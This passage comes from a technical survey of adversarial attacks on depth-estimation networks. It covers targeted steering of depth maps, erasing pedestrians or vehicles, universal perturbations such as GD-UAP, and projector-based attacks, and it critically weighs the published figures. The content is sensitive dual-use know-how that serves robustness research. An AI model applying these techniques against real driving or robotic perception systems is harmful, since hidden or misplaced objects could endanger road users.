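Hu and Okatani used a second network to find the pixels that matter for depth estimation. They had trained it to output a mask that keeps as few pixels as possible while the depth network, with the rest blanked out, still produces a good depth map. Masking alone raised the error on clean images from 0.555 to 0.683 metres. When they computed the mask from the clean image and applied it to the attacked one, the error was 0.692 metres at a budget of 0.05 and 0.706 at 0.1, so masking removed almost all of the attack's effect. They took this as support for their conjecture about pixels that carry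 little depth information, and built a defence on it.

The perturbations looked random and did not follow the mask. This makes sense because a sign method moves every pixel value by a fixed amount, however small its gradient, so the size of the change at a pixel does not indicate how important that pixel is.

Masking may also work partly because an attack computed for one exact input can lose much of its effect when almost anything changes that input. Belousov and colleagues found that mirroring an attacked image left to right, which removes no pixels, cut a DINOv2 depth network's error from 6.41 metres to 2.12. A more direct test would add the perturbation only to the pixels the mask keeps, then only to those it removes, and compare the damage.

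Hu and Okatani also computed a one-step attack on the mask and the depth network together. The error went back up to 1.05 metres at a budget of 0.05, practically the same as for the one-step attack on the unmasked network. Part of this increase may come from the attack spoiling the mask, but the result still means that unimportant pixels are, at most, the easiest route for an attack and that blocking them does not make the network safe.

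### Tests on transformer models

Few published studies attack transformer depth networks one image at a time. The three below all used DINOv2 encoders and NYU Depth V2, and computed the attack on the network's depth output. RMSE is in metres.

| Source | DINOv2 size | Budget | Clean RMSE | Attacked RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belousov and colleagues | Small | 3 | 0.55 | 6.41 |
| Silva and colleagues | Small | 8 | 0.49 | 2.60 |
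| Silva and colleagues | Base | 8 | 0.46 | 2.74 |
| *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* | Base | 8 | 0.396 | 0.645 |
| *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* | Large | 8 | 0.373 | 0.588 |

Belousov and colleagues published the strongest result in May 2026. They used plain PGD with the RMSE itself as the loss, and raised the RMSE to 6.41 metres on NYU Depth V2. Depths in that dataset stop at about 10 metres, so an error this large leaves nothing useful in the depth map. Adding momentum gave nearly the same error, 6.28 metres. Their third attack, SIA, averages the gradient over several copies of the image after randomly resizing, flipping, rotating or adding noise to blocks of each copy. This makes the perturbation harder to remove by processing the image, but SIA reached only 4.11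 metres on the unprotected network.

The smallest budget in the table did by far the most damage. But any perturbation within a budget of 3 is also within a budget of 8, so on the same network the best attack at 8 must be at least as strong as the best one at 3. Either the networks differ in some important way or the attacks with larger budgets were much weaker than those budgets allowed.

Both explanations are plausible. The attack in *Test-Time Defense* took 10 steps, while Belousov and colleagues used 50, but the number of steps alone may not explain such a large gap. On Hu and Okatani's convolutional network, going from five steps to ten at a budget of 0.1 added only about a centimetre to the error. The image sizes could also differ, as could the parts added to DINOv2 to turn its features into depth. Nobody seems to have run the three attacks on one network, which would easily settle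 the matter. Until someone does, each error under attack is best read as a lower limit on how badly that network can fail, and the figure of 0.645 metres is poor evidence that the larger DINOv2 models are robust.

It is also unclear whether a larger encoder helps. In tests by Silva and colleagues, the base model did slightly worse under attack than the small one, but in *Test-Time Defense* the large model did slightly better than the base one. Belousov and colleagues compared all three sizes, but only on image retrieval, where the attacks defeated all of them almost completely.

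As of December 2026, there seems to be no published per-image digital attack on Depth Anything itself. Its first two versions start from DINOv2 encoders, so given the results above, white-box attacks would probably work on them too. The size of the errors is harder to guess because Depth Anything trains the encoder further and adds a much larger decoder. Any error in metres would also depend on how the tester aligned the model's relative depth.

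## Steering the depth map toward a chosen scene

An untargeted attack can distort a depth map so badly that a simple plausibility check might catch it. A targeted attack can instead aim for a believable depth map, such as one of the same street with a cyclist removed.

### Writing the target

Zhang and colleagues mark the object with a mask M, a grid that is 1 on the object and 0 everywhere else, and choose a single depth C for it. Their target is

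t = C · M + y · (1 − M)

where y is the measured depth. Every pixel of the object gets the same depth, so the target is a flat cut-out facing the camera, and everything else should stay where it is.

Wong and colleagues start from the network's clean prediction f(x) and edit it into a complete target map. They can rescale it, mirror it or swap it for the prediction on a different photograph. They can also edit only part of it. For example, to move everything inside a mask closer or farther by a factor of 1 + α, they use

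t = (1 − M) · f(x) + (1 + α) · M · f(x)

To remove an object, they delete its depths and fill the gap by linear interpolation from the depths along its outline. Suppose one row of the depth map crosses a person standing 12 metres away, with the background at 30 metres on the left and 36 on the right:

30, 12, 12, 12, 36

Four equal steps of 1.5 metres lead from 30 to 36, so the target row is

30, 31.5, 33, 34.5, 36

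With a constant depth of 100 metres inside the mask, the same row would become 30, 100, 100, 100, 36. The person would no longer seem close, but a person-shaped hole would remain, with jumps of 70 and 64 metres at its edges. Software that detects sudden changes in depth could still find the outline. Interpolation also removes the outline, but it only estimates the background, so the target would omit a pole standing behind the person.

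The two methods also treat the rest of the image differently. With Zhang and colleagues' target, minimizing the loss also means correcting the network's existing errors outside the object, and the loss can't directly protect pixels that have no laser measurement. The other method uses the clean prediction as the target, so its loss covers every pixel outside the mask, and the error at each of those pixels starts at zero.

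Later physical attacks obtain their target depth maps in other ways. *Physical Adversarial Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation via Shape-Varying Patches* (2024) uses the network's prediction for a second image. In *Projection-based Adversarial Attack using Physics-in-the-Loop Optimization for Monocular Depth Estimation* (2025), Kusakabe, Hirose and colleagues photographed the scene without the object and used the depth map of that photograph. The target then includes the depth of the real background instead of an interpolated one, but the attacker needs prior access to the scene without the object.

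### Computing the perturbation

Wong and colleagues minimise the relative difference between the prediction and the target, taken over all pixels:

L = |f(x + δ) − t| / t

Their algorithm is short:

1. Start with δ = 0.
2. Clip every entry of δ to the range from −ε to ε.
3. Run the network on x + δ and compute L and its gradient with respect to δ.
4. Subtract η times the gradient from δ, where η is the learning rate.
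5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until 500 steps are complete, then clip once more.

If the budget is 0.02 and one entry of the perturbation is 0.019, a step of +0.004 raises it to 0.023, and clipping reduces it to 0.02. The entry stays at that limit until the gradient changes sign.

Wong and colleagues tried seven learning rates for each network and budget and kept the best. For Monodepth2, the best rate ranged from 0.1 at the smallest budget to 5 at the largest, so a tester who used one rate throughout could easily underestimate the attack at some budgets.

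Unlike the sign methods, this algorithm also uses the size of the gradient, so pixels with little influence on the loss barely change. Its perturbations therefore suggest where in the image the attack acts.

### Why pushing away from the original depth overshoots

Wong and colleagues compared their method with Dense Adversary Generation (DAG). *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2017) introduced DAG to attack networks that label each pixel or object. DAG assigns every pixel a random wrong label. It then lowers the correct label's score and raises the wrong one's, and drops a pixel from the calculation once the network mislabels it. On one segmentation network, DAG cut the accuracy score from 65.5 to 4.1 per cent. When Xie and colleagues shuffled the values of the same perturbations, the score stayed at 65.5, so the drop in accuracy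 came from the perturbations' pattern, not their size.

When the target is a label, the two parts of the loss reinforce each other. Only the ranking of the scores matters, so pushing the correct label's score lower than necessary does no harm. A depth target is a specific number, so an attack can overshoot it as well as fall short.

Suppose the network predicts 10 metres and the target is 11. A depth version of DAG would reward predictions for being close to 11 and also for being far from 10. With squared errors, the attacker minimises

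(p − 11)² − (p − 10)² = 21 − 2p

where p is the new prediction. This equals −1 at the target, but it is −19 at 20 metres and −139 at 80 metres, so the best value of p is as large as possible. With absolute errors, the loss is −1 at 11 metres and at every greater distance, which means that nothing pulls an overshooting prediction back. Without the second term, the loss is (p − 11)², and its minimum is at 11.

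In tests on Monodepth2 with targets 5 and 10 per cent closer or farther, DAG consistently gave higher errors than the single-term loss at the same budgets, and its results generally varied more between images. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to DAG, because Wong and colleagues do not mention adapting its rule for dropping finished pixels. The obvious equivalent for depth is to drop a pixel once it reaches the target.

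A NeurIPS reviewer of Wong and colleagues' paper objected that the method only replaces DAG's objective function with an existing one, which seems right. The reviewer also found the success of white-box attacks on depth unsurprising. That is reasonable too, but it was much harder to predict which targets an attack could reach.

### Rescaling the whole scene

Wong and colleagues attacked the stereo-trained version of Monodepth2, which predicts metric depth, on 200 KITTI street images. The table gives their results, with budgets on the 0 to 255 scale. The last column gives the fraction of the gap to the target that the attack closed. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is for the farther target and the second for the closer one.

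| Target | Budget | Error without an attack | Error with the attack | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% farther or closer | 0.5 | 4.8%, 5.3% | About 1% | 79%, 81% |
| 10% farther or closer | 0.5 | 9.1%, 11.1% | About 3% | 67%, 73% |
| 10% farther or closer | 5.1 | 9.1%, 11.1% | Below 0.5% | Over 94%, over 95% |
| 30% farther or closer | 5.1 | 23.1%, 42.9% | About 1% | 96%, 98% |
| 45% farther or closer | 5.1 | 31.0%, 81.8% | Below 2% | Over 93%, over 97% |

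At the largest budget, a car 20 metres away could therefore appear at about 29 metres or at about 11. The budget for the last row is slightly uncertain because the paper's supplement gives it as 0.02 in one place and 0.01 in another. The results at 45 per cent varied much more from image to image, so the attack probably fell well short on some images despite the low average.

With smaller budgets, the attack could rescale the scene only so far, by about 15 per cent at a budget of 0.5 and about 20 per cent at 1.3. Beyond that, each further 5 per cent in the target added about 4 percentage points of error, roughly as if the depth map had stopped changing. For example, a prediction stuck at 1.15 times its clean value has an error of 4.2 per cent against a target of 1.20 times that value and 8 per cent against a target of 1.25 times.

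Wong and colleagues also report that at large scales it is generally easier to push a scene farther away than to pull it closer. Part of this difference may come from the error measure, which divides by the target depth. If a surface starts at 10 metres and the attack misses its target by 10 centimetres, the error is 0.8 per cent for a target of 13 metres but 1.4 per cent for a target of 7 metres.

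The published paper reports errors by distance for the smaller scales. Most of the error was on surfaces about 10 metres away. Misjudging depth at that distance can be a problem for a driving system, although at the largest budget, a 0.5 per cent error at 10 metres is a difference of only 5 centimetres from the attacker's target depth.

The pixel changes were concentrated along the edges of objects and on the road. Wong and colleagues concluded that networks depend heavily on edges to set the scale of a scene. That fits van Dijk and de Croon's finding that Monodepth could fill in a car from its bottom and side edges. The location of the changes is still indirect evidence, because small changes can have a large effect even in places where the network does not normally get its information about scale.

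They also give the size of each perturbation, as an L1 norm (a total of absolute changes):

| Target, at the largest budget | Perturbation size |
|---|---|
| 5% closer | 0.0124 |
| 5% farther | 0.0126 |
| 10% closer | 0.0160 |
| 10% farther | 0.0161 |
| Horizontal flip | 0.0326 |
| Another street | 0.0348 |

These figures can't be averages over single pixel values, because the last two exceed 0.02, the most any one value may change. They may be sums over the three colour channels, averaged over pixels. The maximum would then be 0.06, and the attack would have used about a quarter of it for a 10 per cent rescaling and more than half for a new scene. The ratios between the figures are more reliable than their units. Doubling the rescaling from 5 to 10 per cent took less than a third more perturbation, and mirroring the scene took twice as much as a 10 per cent rescaling.

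### Flipping the scene

Rescaling a depth map keeps the layout of the scene. To test whether an attack could change the layout, Wong and colleagues used mirror images of the clean depth map as targets. Horizontal flips mostly worked at the highest perturbation limit. Where the two sides of a street differed, the attack removed surfaces from one side and added them to the other in the predicted depth map.

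Removing a white wall took surprisingly little perturbation. Wong and colleagues suggested this was because white is at one end of the range of pixel values. But black is at the other end, and black vehicles needed large perturbations, so the explanation doesn't fit both cases, and they left the question open.

Vertical flips were the hardest target tried on Monodepth2, with an error of about 15 per cent even at the largest budget. The better attempts left ripples in the depth map. In the worse ones, parts of the cars and the road stayed at the bottom of the map, where the attack was supposed to put distant surfaces.

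Wong and colleagues attribute this to the scene layout the network learned. In KITTI the camera is always upright, so the road is at the bottom and the sky is at the top. When they tested the network on upside-down photographs, it predicted that the sky was near, which supports their explanation. One of their reviewers pointed to another likely cause, which is that training probably included images mirrored left to right but perhaps none turned upside down. The network would then have learned to produce depth maps of mirrored streets but not of inverted ones.

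Indoors, Wong and colleagues found it easier to flip the predicted depth map vertically than horizontally, the reverse of the outdoor result. They attacked VNL, a 2019 network trained on measured depth from NYU Depth V2. They attribute the difference partly to rooms having more varied layouts than streets, so the network doesn't learn a strong tendency to place far surfaces at the top. They add that rooms are also less symmetrical from left to right, which makes a horizontal flip a bigger change.

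Symmetry also complicates the comparison of vertical flips between street and indoor scenes. A column of a street's depth map might read 80, 40, 20, 10 and 5 metres from top to bottom. Before any attack, its average relative error against its mirror image is 394 per cent. A column through a room, from ceiling to far wall to floor, might read 3, 4, 5, 4 and 2 metres, and the same error is only 17 per cent.

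An error of 15 per cent after an attack could mean that the attack flipped most of the depth map for a street but changed almost nothing in the one for a room. Wong and colleagues do not give the errors before the attack, which would show how far each depth map moved toward its target. The indoor test also used only 20 images and a different kind of network. The upside-down photographs are better evidence of a learned layout than the difference between streets and rooms.

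### Replacing the scene with another

The most ambitious attacks make the network predict the depth map of a different street. Wong and colleagues used the network's prediction for one KITTI image as the target for another. In their examples, the altered depth maps showed trees in place of a road sign, walls and vegetation on open streets, and an empty road in place of a city street with vehicles.

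The depth map seems to have been easier to steer toward the replacement scenes than toward a vertical flip of the photograph's own scene, even though the replacements contained structures absent from the photograph. This makes sense if the main obstacle is the layout the model has learned, because every replacement was still an upright street with the road at the bottom. An attacker can probably choose freely among scenes that resemble the training data, but much less freely among other scenes.

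The only evidence for this experiment is pictures. A reviewer complained that it had no error measurements and no clear rule for choosing the target depth maps, and suggested using the depth map of the previous or next video frame. The published version still lacks both the measurements and a clear rule. The pictures show that the attack can replace one depth map with another, but not how often it works or how closely the result matches the target.

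### Moving an object to a chosen distance

Zhang and colleagues tested single objects on a larger scale, with a budget of 16 and a target depth of 100 metres. The table gives the masked mean depth in metres, and the last column shows how much of the gap the momentum method closed.

| Encoder | Clean | FGSM | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 20.76 | 23.51 | 72.33 | 72.35 | 65% |
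| VGG-16 | 20.57 | 24.63 | 74.82 | 76.47 | 70% |
| ResNet-50 | 20.82 | 25.27 | 78.72 | 79.78 | 74% |
| ResNet-101 | 21.34 | 31.14 | 56.35 | 56.65 | 45% |

A single attack step was nearly useless for steering, moving the average object by 3 to 5 metres on three of the networks and by 10 metres on ResNet-101. In the untargeted tests, one step had more than doubled the error on all four networks. Steering is harder because moving one object by 79 metres without changing the rest takes repeated correction, while almost any change in the wrong direction adds error. ResNet-101 was again the least robust network after one step and the most robust after twenty.

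None of the attacks got near 100 metres, possibly because of the data rather than the budget. KITTI contains few measured depths beyond about 80 metres, so a network may rarely predict anything farther. A target of 60 metres would show more clearly how well the attacks can produce a chosen depth.

Zhang and colleagues varied the target distance for one black car, whose average predicted depth was 11.4 metres on the clean image. Their attacks changed the prediction to as little as 4.4 metres and as much as 80.8, with several distances in between. They describe this as moving an object to an arbitrary distance, but the result covers only one car in one image. The range is still wide enough to matter, since a car predicted at 4.4 metres might trigger emergency braking and a planner might ignore one at 80.8 metres.

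They also say that the rest of the depth map barely changed, and point to a pole that kept its shape. They do not report the error outside the mask, so the pictures are the only evidence for this claim too.

### Rescaling, removing and shifting objects

Wong and colleagues used a much smaller budget and more varied edits. They first rescaled the predicted depth of all objects in one category while keeping the rest of the scene fixed. For vehicles and for vegetation, the error was about 0.5 per cent when the target was 5 per cent closer or farther, and about 1 per cent when the target was 10 per cent closer or farther. People and traffic signs were harder, with errors of about 3 and 6 per cent.

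An error of 6 per cent is large when the target is only 10 per cent away. If the errors are averages inside the mask, the attack moved the predicted depths of people and signs about a third of the way to the farther target, compared with almost nine tenths for vehicles.

Wong and colleagues attribute the difficulty of local changes to the network's use of global context, since altering one part of the depth map also disturbs others. That may not explain the difference between categories. People and signs are small in the image, so a large share of their pixels lie near an edge, where the target changes abruptly from shifted to unshifted depth. Comparing people and vehicles of the same size in the image would help separate the effect of size from that of category.

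To remove objects, they used the interpolated targets described above. Their examples show pedestrians, cyclists, cars and a truck disappearing from the depth map. The attack could also be selective. In one image, several pedestrians vanished while another on the right stayed, and in a second image, a truck and a car vanished while the cars in the middle of the road remained. The result looked like an ordinary road with less traffic, so no plausibility check on the depth map alone would reject it. They give no success rate for either object removal or whole-scene replacement.

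Removing an object from a depth map doesn't always require gradients. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation Using Evolutionary Multi-objective Optimization* (2021) searched for perturbations by trial and selection, and made a table shelf and a door vanish from the depth maps of real indoor images. A sofa was difficult to remove, and the paper suggested that tall rectangular objects are the most vulnerable. Kusakabe and colleagues later made almost all of a sofa disappear using projected light and a different search method. The earlier difficulty may have come from the search method rather than the sofa's shape, although visible light is also a much stronger disturbance.

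To shift an object, an attack has to remove it in one place and create it in another. Wong and colleagues moved objects left or right by about 8 per cent of the image. One shift put a cyclist directly in front of the camera car, and another put a truck in the wrong lane, where it looked like oncoming traffic. They also moved vehicles upward by about 42 per cent, which left cars floating in the air. The perturbation was strongest around the object and the place it moved to.

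The floating cars are surprising because these networks rely heavily on vertical position to estimate depth. The scene layout they have learned seems to make it harder to flip an entire street upside down than to put a single car in an impossible place. Such cues make some outputs harder to produce, but absurd ones are still possible.

All of these attacks treat each image separately. A reviewer repeatedly asked about the purpose of altering a single frame, and still had doubts after the authors replied. A car that vanishes for one frame may do little harm to software that tracks objects over time. Wong and colleagues did not test whether, over a sequence of frames, they could keep an object hidden or move it along a smooth false path.

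### Confining the perturbation to one side of the outline

When an attack on the whole image removed a person from the depth map, some of the changed pixels were far from that person. To find out whether these mattered, Wong and colleagues repeated the removals under two restrictions. When the attack could change only pixels inside the object's mask, it removed one cyclist completely but in other cases erased only the outer part of the object. The attack still removed parts of the object when it could change only pixels outside the mask.

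Wong and colleagues concluded that the network uses context from elsewhere in the image, and that an attacker can exploit this.

The experiment with outside pixels does not show how far from the person the altered pixels can be and still have an effect. The attack could change everything outside the mask, including the pixels right beside the person, and a convolutional filter centred just inside the outline also covers some pixels just outside it. Wong and colleagues ask whether a billboard could make a car disappear. Testing this would require leaving a wide margin around the car unchanged and checking whether the attack still works. Widening the margin in steps would also show how quickly the effect fades with distance.

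The failures of the inside-only attacks are also ambiguous. A person 20 pixels wide and 60 pixels high covers about 1 per cent of a 640 × 192 image, so an attack confined to that person can change only about 1 per cent of the pixels. It might fail because the surrounding context still indicates a person, or because it can change too few pixels. A fairer control would let the attack change the same number of pixels elsewhere in the image.

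### Adding and weakening perturbations

Wong and colleagues also tested combining and weakening perturbations. They computed one perturbation to make a scene appear 10 per cent closer and another to make it appear 10 per cent farther away, then added both to the same image. The two cancelled, and the depth map returned almost to its clean state.

This is unsurprising, because the sum of the two perturbations was very small, so the image with both added was nearly the clean image. The test does show that the two perturbations were close to negatives of each other. This is expected if the network behaves almost linearly for small changes, since the direction that increases depth is then the reverse of the direction that decreases it.

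For the other test, the researchers took a perturbation that flipped a scene's depth map horizontally and added it at 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent of its strength. The depth map changed smoothly from the original to the mirror image. They suggest that an attacker could adjust the strength to gradually change one property of the scene and leave the others alone, but the test used only one scene, which is weak evidence for such a general claim.

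In this example the depth map changed gradually with the strength of the perturbation, so there was no clear point at which the attack succeeded. An attack on a classifier has such a point because the label stays the same until the perturbation is strong enough to change it. For depth, a defence that halves the strength of a perturbation may leave a good part of its effect in place, and a test that counts only fully reached targets would miss this.

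### Steering newer networks

A third reviewer doubted whether findings from Monodepth2 would hold for most depth networks. The published paper added results for PackNet, another convolutional network, alongside those for VNL, but the question is still open for transformers. The DINOv2 attacks in the previous section, including those in *Test-Time Defense*, only tried to raise the error. The closest evidence on steering comes from three attacks that each differ from an invisible change to a single photograph.

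Zhang, Zhou and Yin (2025), in *BiTAA*, tested Monodepth2, DPT-Large and the first version of Depth Anything. Their loss compares the logarithm of the attacked depth d with that of the clean depth d₀ at each pixel of an object:

(log d − log d₀ − sβ)²

Here s is +1 to push the object away and −1 to pull it closer, and β sets the size of the shift. With β = 0.10, the target is about 10.5 per cent farther or 9.5 per cent closer. The two shifts are the same size on a logarithmic scale, which avoids the bias in relative error.

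The average shifts were close to the targets. For targets of 0.04, 0.06 and 0.10 farther, they were 0.042, 0.059 and 0.102, respectively. For the same targets in the closer direction, they were 0.048, 0.061 and 0.108. But this attack has more freedom than one that limits pixel changes, because it edits a 3D model of the object, including its shape and colour, and then renders pictures of it.

The overall relative error rose only from 0.188 to 0.199 in the main comparison. A shift of 10 per cent can easily go unnoticed within the ordinary error of a network that is already wrong by 19 per cent on average. A tester who measures only the error against true depth could therefore miss a completely successful attack.

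*Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer* (Song, Luo and colleagues, 2026) changes pixels directly to attack VGGT, a transformer that turns one or more photographs into depth maps, camera positions and a cloud of 3D points. The attack minimizes the average distance of the predicted points from the origin of the coordinate system, so if it succeeds, the whole predicted scene collapses toward a single point. This target covers the whole scene, but it is much cruder than the depth map of a different street.

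Success was measured by the Chamfer distance, which compares two point clouds by matching each point to its nearest neighbour in the other cloud. In one case study, 20 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) raised the distance from 0.02 to 1.82. On single photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday images, 20 steps of PGD gave an average distance of 1.54, and a network trained to generate the perturbations in one pass gave 1.57.

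In Song and colleagues' test, Gaussian noise gave 0.53, about a third of the attack's effect, though they call the effect of random noise negligible. Their trained generator made fairly large changes. Its reported signal-to-noise ratio of 29.8 decibels corresponds to a typical change of about 8 levels on the 0 to 255 scale, more than Wong and colleagues allowed at any pixel.

The depth maps also deteriorated, although the loss used only the 3D points. Song and colleagues attribute this to the features that VGGT's outputs share. They show the damage to depth in pictures but report no depth error after alignment. Alignment would undo any part of the collapse that is a uniform shrinking of the scene.

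Kusakabe and colleagues used a projector to attack the small version of Depth Anything V2 in a one-twelfth-scale model room. They tried to make the network predict the depth map of the room without a locker. They measured how much of the locker remained with a presence rate, which is 1 if the locker is fully present in the depth map and 0 if the prediction matches the background. After 1,700 rounds of 32 light patterns each, the rate was 0.312, and most of the locker, except its edges, appeared to lie at the depth of the wall behind it. The attack used only the network's output, not its gradients. The result suggests that Depth Anything V2 can be steered for at least one object, but the projected pattern was plainly visible.

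## Finding one perturbation that works on every image

The attacks described so far compute a new perturbation for each image, which is too slow for attacking a live camera feed. *The Vulnerability of Semantic Segmentation Networks to Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Driving* (2021) gives the example of a driving camera that records 20 frames per second. At that rate, an attacker has 50 milliseconds per frame, but the method of Wong and colleagues takes 500 gradient steps per image, or 600,000 steps for one minute of video.

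With a universal perturbation, the attacker does all the computing in advance and then adds the same array to every frame. The attacker then no longer needs the network or its gradients, and doesn't need to know what the camera sees. Because every frame is affected, software that tracks objects over time can't recover by waiting for a clean one.

### The universal objective

The attacker wants the δ that solves

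maximise (1/N) Σ L(f(x_n + δ), y_n), with |δ_i| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

where x_1 to x_N are training images and y_n is the true depth map of image n, or the clean prediction f(x_n) in its place.

Averaging over images makes this harder than attacking one image. Brightening a pixel may strengthen the attack on one street image and weaken it on another, so δ has to be a compromise. With the same budget, a universal perturbation cannot do more damage to an image than the best perturbation for that image alone.

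A universal perturbation can still do a lot of damage when the gradients of different images agree only slightly. In the toy model used earlier, a perturbation moved a predicted depth by 18.4 metres when every change had the right sign and by about 0.03 metres when the signs were random. If a universal perturbation has the right sign for 55 per cent of the values and the wrong sign for 45 per cent, it keeps a tenth of the full effect, or 1.8 metres, which is about 60 times the effect of random signs.

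The mean error can also hide an uneven result. A perturbation that adds 40 metres of error to one image in ten and none to the rest raises the mean error by the same amount as one that adds 4 metres to every image. A tester should therefore also report how many images the perturbation damages. Both figures should come from images that were not used to compute the perturbation, because δ has hundreds of thousands of adjustable values and can easily overfit a small training set.

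Universal perturbations first appeared in work on classifiers. Chaubey and colleagues explain them by the shape of the decision boundary, where the predicted label changes. Parts of this boundary near different images are correlated, so a single direction can move many images across it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues published the original algorithm in 2016. It goes through the training images in turn, skipping any image whose label the current perturbation already changes. For each remaining image, it adds the smallest further perturbation that changes the label.

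A depth network has no such boundary. Any perturbation changes the depth map a little, so the algorithm has no natural point at which to skip an image.

### GD-UAP, an attack computed without images

Mopuri and colleagues avoided this problem by ignoring the network's output. Their method, GD-UAP, looks for a perturbation that produces the largest possible activations inside the network. It needs the network's weights, but in its basic form it computes the perturbation without any images. The loss is

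Loss = −log( ‖l_1(δ)‖ × ‖l_2(δ)‖ × … × ‖l_K(δ)‖ )

Here l_i(δ) is the output of layer i when the network's input is the perturbation alone. The bars mean the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared activations. K is the number of layers in the product, all of them convolutional. In networks built from residual blocks, such as ResNet, Mopuri and colleagues used the last layer of each block and the convolutional layers outside the blocks. The minus sign turns the search for large activations into a minimisation.

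Mopuri and colleagues found that multiplying the layers' activation norms gave stronger perturbations than adding them, probably because a sum favours layers whose activations are already large. Suppose two layers have norms of 100 and 1. Raising the first to 110 increases the sum by 10, while raising the second to 2 increases it by only 1. The first change raises the product from 100 to 110, and the second raises it from 100 to 200. With a product, the attack gains as much from doubling a small norm as from doubling a large one. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum of logarithms, which avoids extreme values.

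The idea is that a spurious signal in an early layer will disturb every layer after it. On VGG-16, an image classifier, the relative change in activations grew steadily from the first layers to the last.

The optimisation starts from random values between −10 and 10, the maximum perturbation allowed on the 0 to 255 scale, and clips the perturbation after every step. Many values soon reach the limit, where clipping cancels any update that would take them past it. GD-UAP therefore tracks the share of values at the limit and halves the whole perturbation when that share almost stops growing. This keeps the pattern but lets the values grow again. An earlier version halved the perturbation every 300 steps, regardless of how many values had reached the limit.

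Mopuri and colleagues decided when to stop optimizing the perturbation by measuring its effect on 1,000 photographs. For the depth networks, which were trained on KITTI, these photographs came from Places-205, an unrelated collection of scenes. In practice, the attacker therefore needs some images, but they don't have to be related to the training data.

### Adding a range prior or real images

A perturbation that activates the network on its own may have little effect when added to an image. Suppose a unit in the network outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. If the perturbation alone contributes 3, the unit's activation is 3. If a real image contributes −20 to the same unit, the total is −17 and the activation is zero with or without the attack. This is a serious problem for GD-UAP because the perturbation's values lie between −10 and 10, while a real image's values range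 from 0 to 255.

The range prior addresses this with fake images made of Gaussian noise. The noise has the same mean as the training data, and 99.9 per cent of its values fall between 0 and 255. GD-UAP takes random crops of this noise, sometimes blurred or rotated, adds the perturbation to them, and maximises the resulting activations. The attacker needs only the mean and range of the pixel values, and still no real images from the target dataset.

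The data prior replaces the noise with real images, here 10,000 from KITTI's training set. The loss stays the same, so it uses no depth measurements and does not directly reward a wrong depth map.

### What GD-UAP did to Monodepth

Mopuri and colleagues tested two versions of Monodepth, with ResNet-50 and VGG encoders, on KITTI's Eigen split. The perturbation budget was 10. The last row gives the error from always predicting the mean training depth.

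| Input or prediction | ResNet-50: relative error | RMSE | Within 1.25 | VGG: relative error | RMSE | Within 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 0.133 | 5.55 m | 83% | 0.148 | 5.93 m | 80% |
| Random noise | 0.134 | 5.58 m | 83% | 0.149 | 5.95 m | 80% |
| GD-UAP, no images | 0.201 | 6.60 m | 69% | 0.192 | 6.63 m | 70% |
| GD-UAP, range prior | 0.319 | 9.06 m | 46% | 0.212 | 6.99 m | 66% |
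| GD-UAP, real images | 0.380 | 10.98 m | 71% | 0.355 | 10.59 m | 71% |
| Mean training depth | 0.361 | 8.10 m | 64% | 0.361 | 8.10 m | 64% |

On the ResNet-50 version, even the perturbation computed without images raised the relative error by half, far more than random noise did.

The two priors are harder to rank. On the ResNet-50 version, real images gave the highest relative error and RMSE, but the range prior did far more harm as measured by the 1.25 threshold. Mopuri and colleagues conclude that the perturbation computed with real images changes the predicted depth at fewer pixels than the range prior does, but by much more. In their examples, the network often missed nearby objects completely and predicted a very large depth in their place.

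A rough calculation supports this. With real images, the share of pixels within a factor of 1.25 fell by 12 percentage points. If those pixels account for all of the added squared error, each is wrong by about 27 metres. With the range prior, the share fell by 37 points, and the same calculation gives an error of about 12 metres per pixel.

The two perturbations also seem to push depth in different directions. With the range prior, Mopuri and colleagues report an RMSE of 0.640 between the natural logarithms of predicted and true depth. If all the errors were overestimates, a value that high would require a relative error of at least 0.63. The relative error was 0.319, so many surfaces must have appeared too near. With real images, the logarithmic error was only 0.402, which fits a smaller number of large overestimates.

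Only some combinations of network, prior and measure support Mopuri and colleagues' claim that their perturbations made the network worse than the constant mean prediction. With the range prior, the ResNet-50 version did worse than the mean by RMSE and the threshold measure but better by relative error. With the perturbation computed using real images, it did worse by RMSE and relative error but better by the threshold measure. Both networks still did better than the mean on all three measures with the perturbation computed without images, as did the VGG version with the range prior.

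The range prior's effect also depended strongly on the network. Its generalized fooling rate, the share of pixels whose prediction changed by a factor of 1.25 or more, was 48 per cent on the ResNet-50 version and 23 per cent on the VGG version. Among classifiers the order was reversed, with the range prior changing 63 per cent of VGG-16's labels and 37 per cent of ResNet-152's. These results don't support a general claim that residual networks are easier or harder to attack.

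These errors are probably well below the largest that a universal perturbation with a budget of 10 could cause in Monodepth, because GD-UAP is not designed to maximise the depth error. There is no comparison with an attack that follows the gradient of the average depth loss on the same networks. Zhang and colleagues later used a depth loss of this kind, alone and combined with a segmentation loss, but on other networks and with a larger budget.

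Mopuri and colleagues compared GD-UAP on classifiers with the original algorithm, which directly targets the label. When both methods had real images to work with, GD-UAP changed 84 per cent of GoogLeNet's labels, against 79 per cent for the original. On ResNet-152 it changed 67 per cent, against 84 per cent. GD-UAP's advantage is clearest when the attacker has no suitable images. With only noise to work with, it changed 71 per cent of GoogLeNet's labels, against 11 per cent for the original.

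### Universal perturbations for two cameras

A stereo network estimates disparity by matching points between a left and a right picture. Berger, Agrawal and colleagues (2022), in *Stereoscopic Universal Perturbations across Different Architectures and Datasets*, computed one perturbation for left pictures and another for right pictures. Their algorithm goes through KITTI one image pair at a time and takes the gradient of the disparity error, measured against the network's prediction for the clean pair. It then adds a small step to the running perturbations and clips them to the budget.

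Each perturbation is a 64 × 64 tile that repeats across the image. A full-size perturbation for the 640 × 256 images would have 40 times as many values to adjust. It could also exploit the fact that the road is always at the bottom and the sky at the top, which would not help on other kinds of scene. A repeating tile can't rely on that layout because the same pattern has to work in every part of the image.

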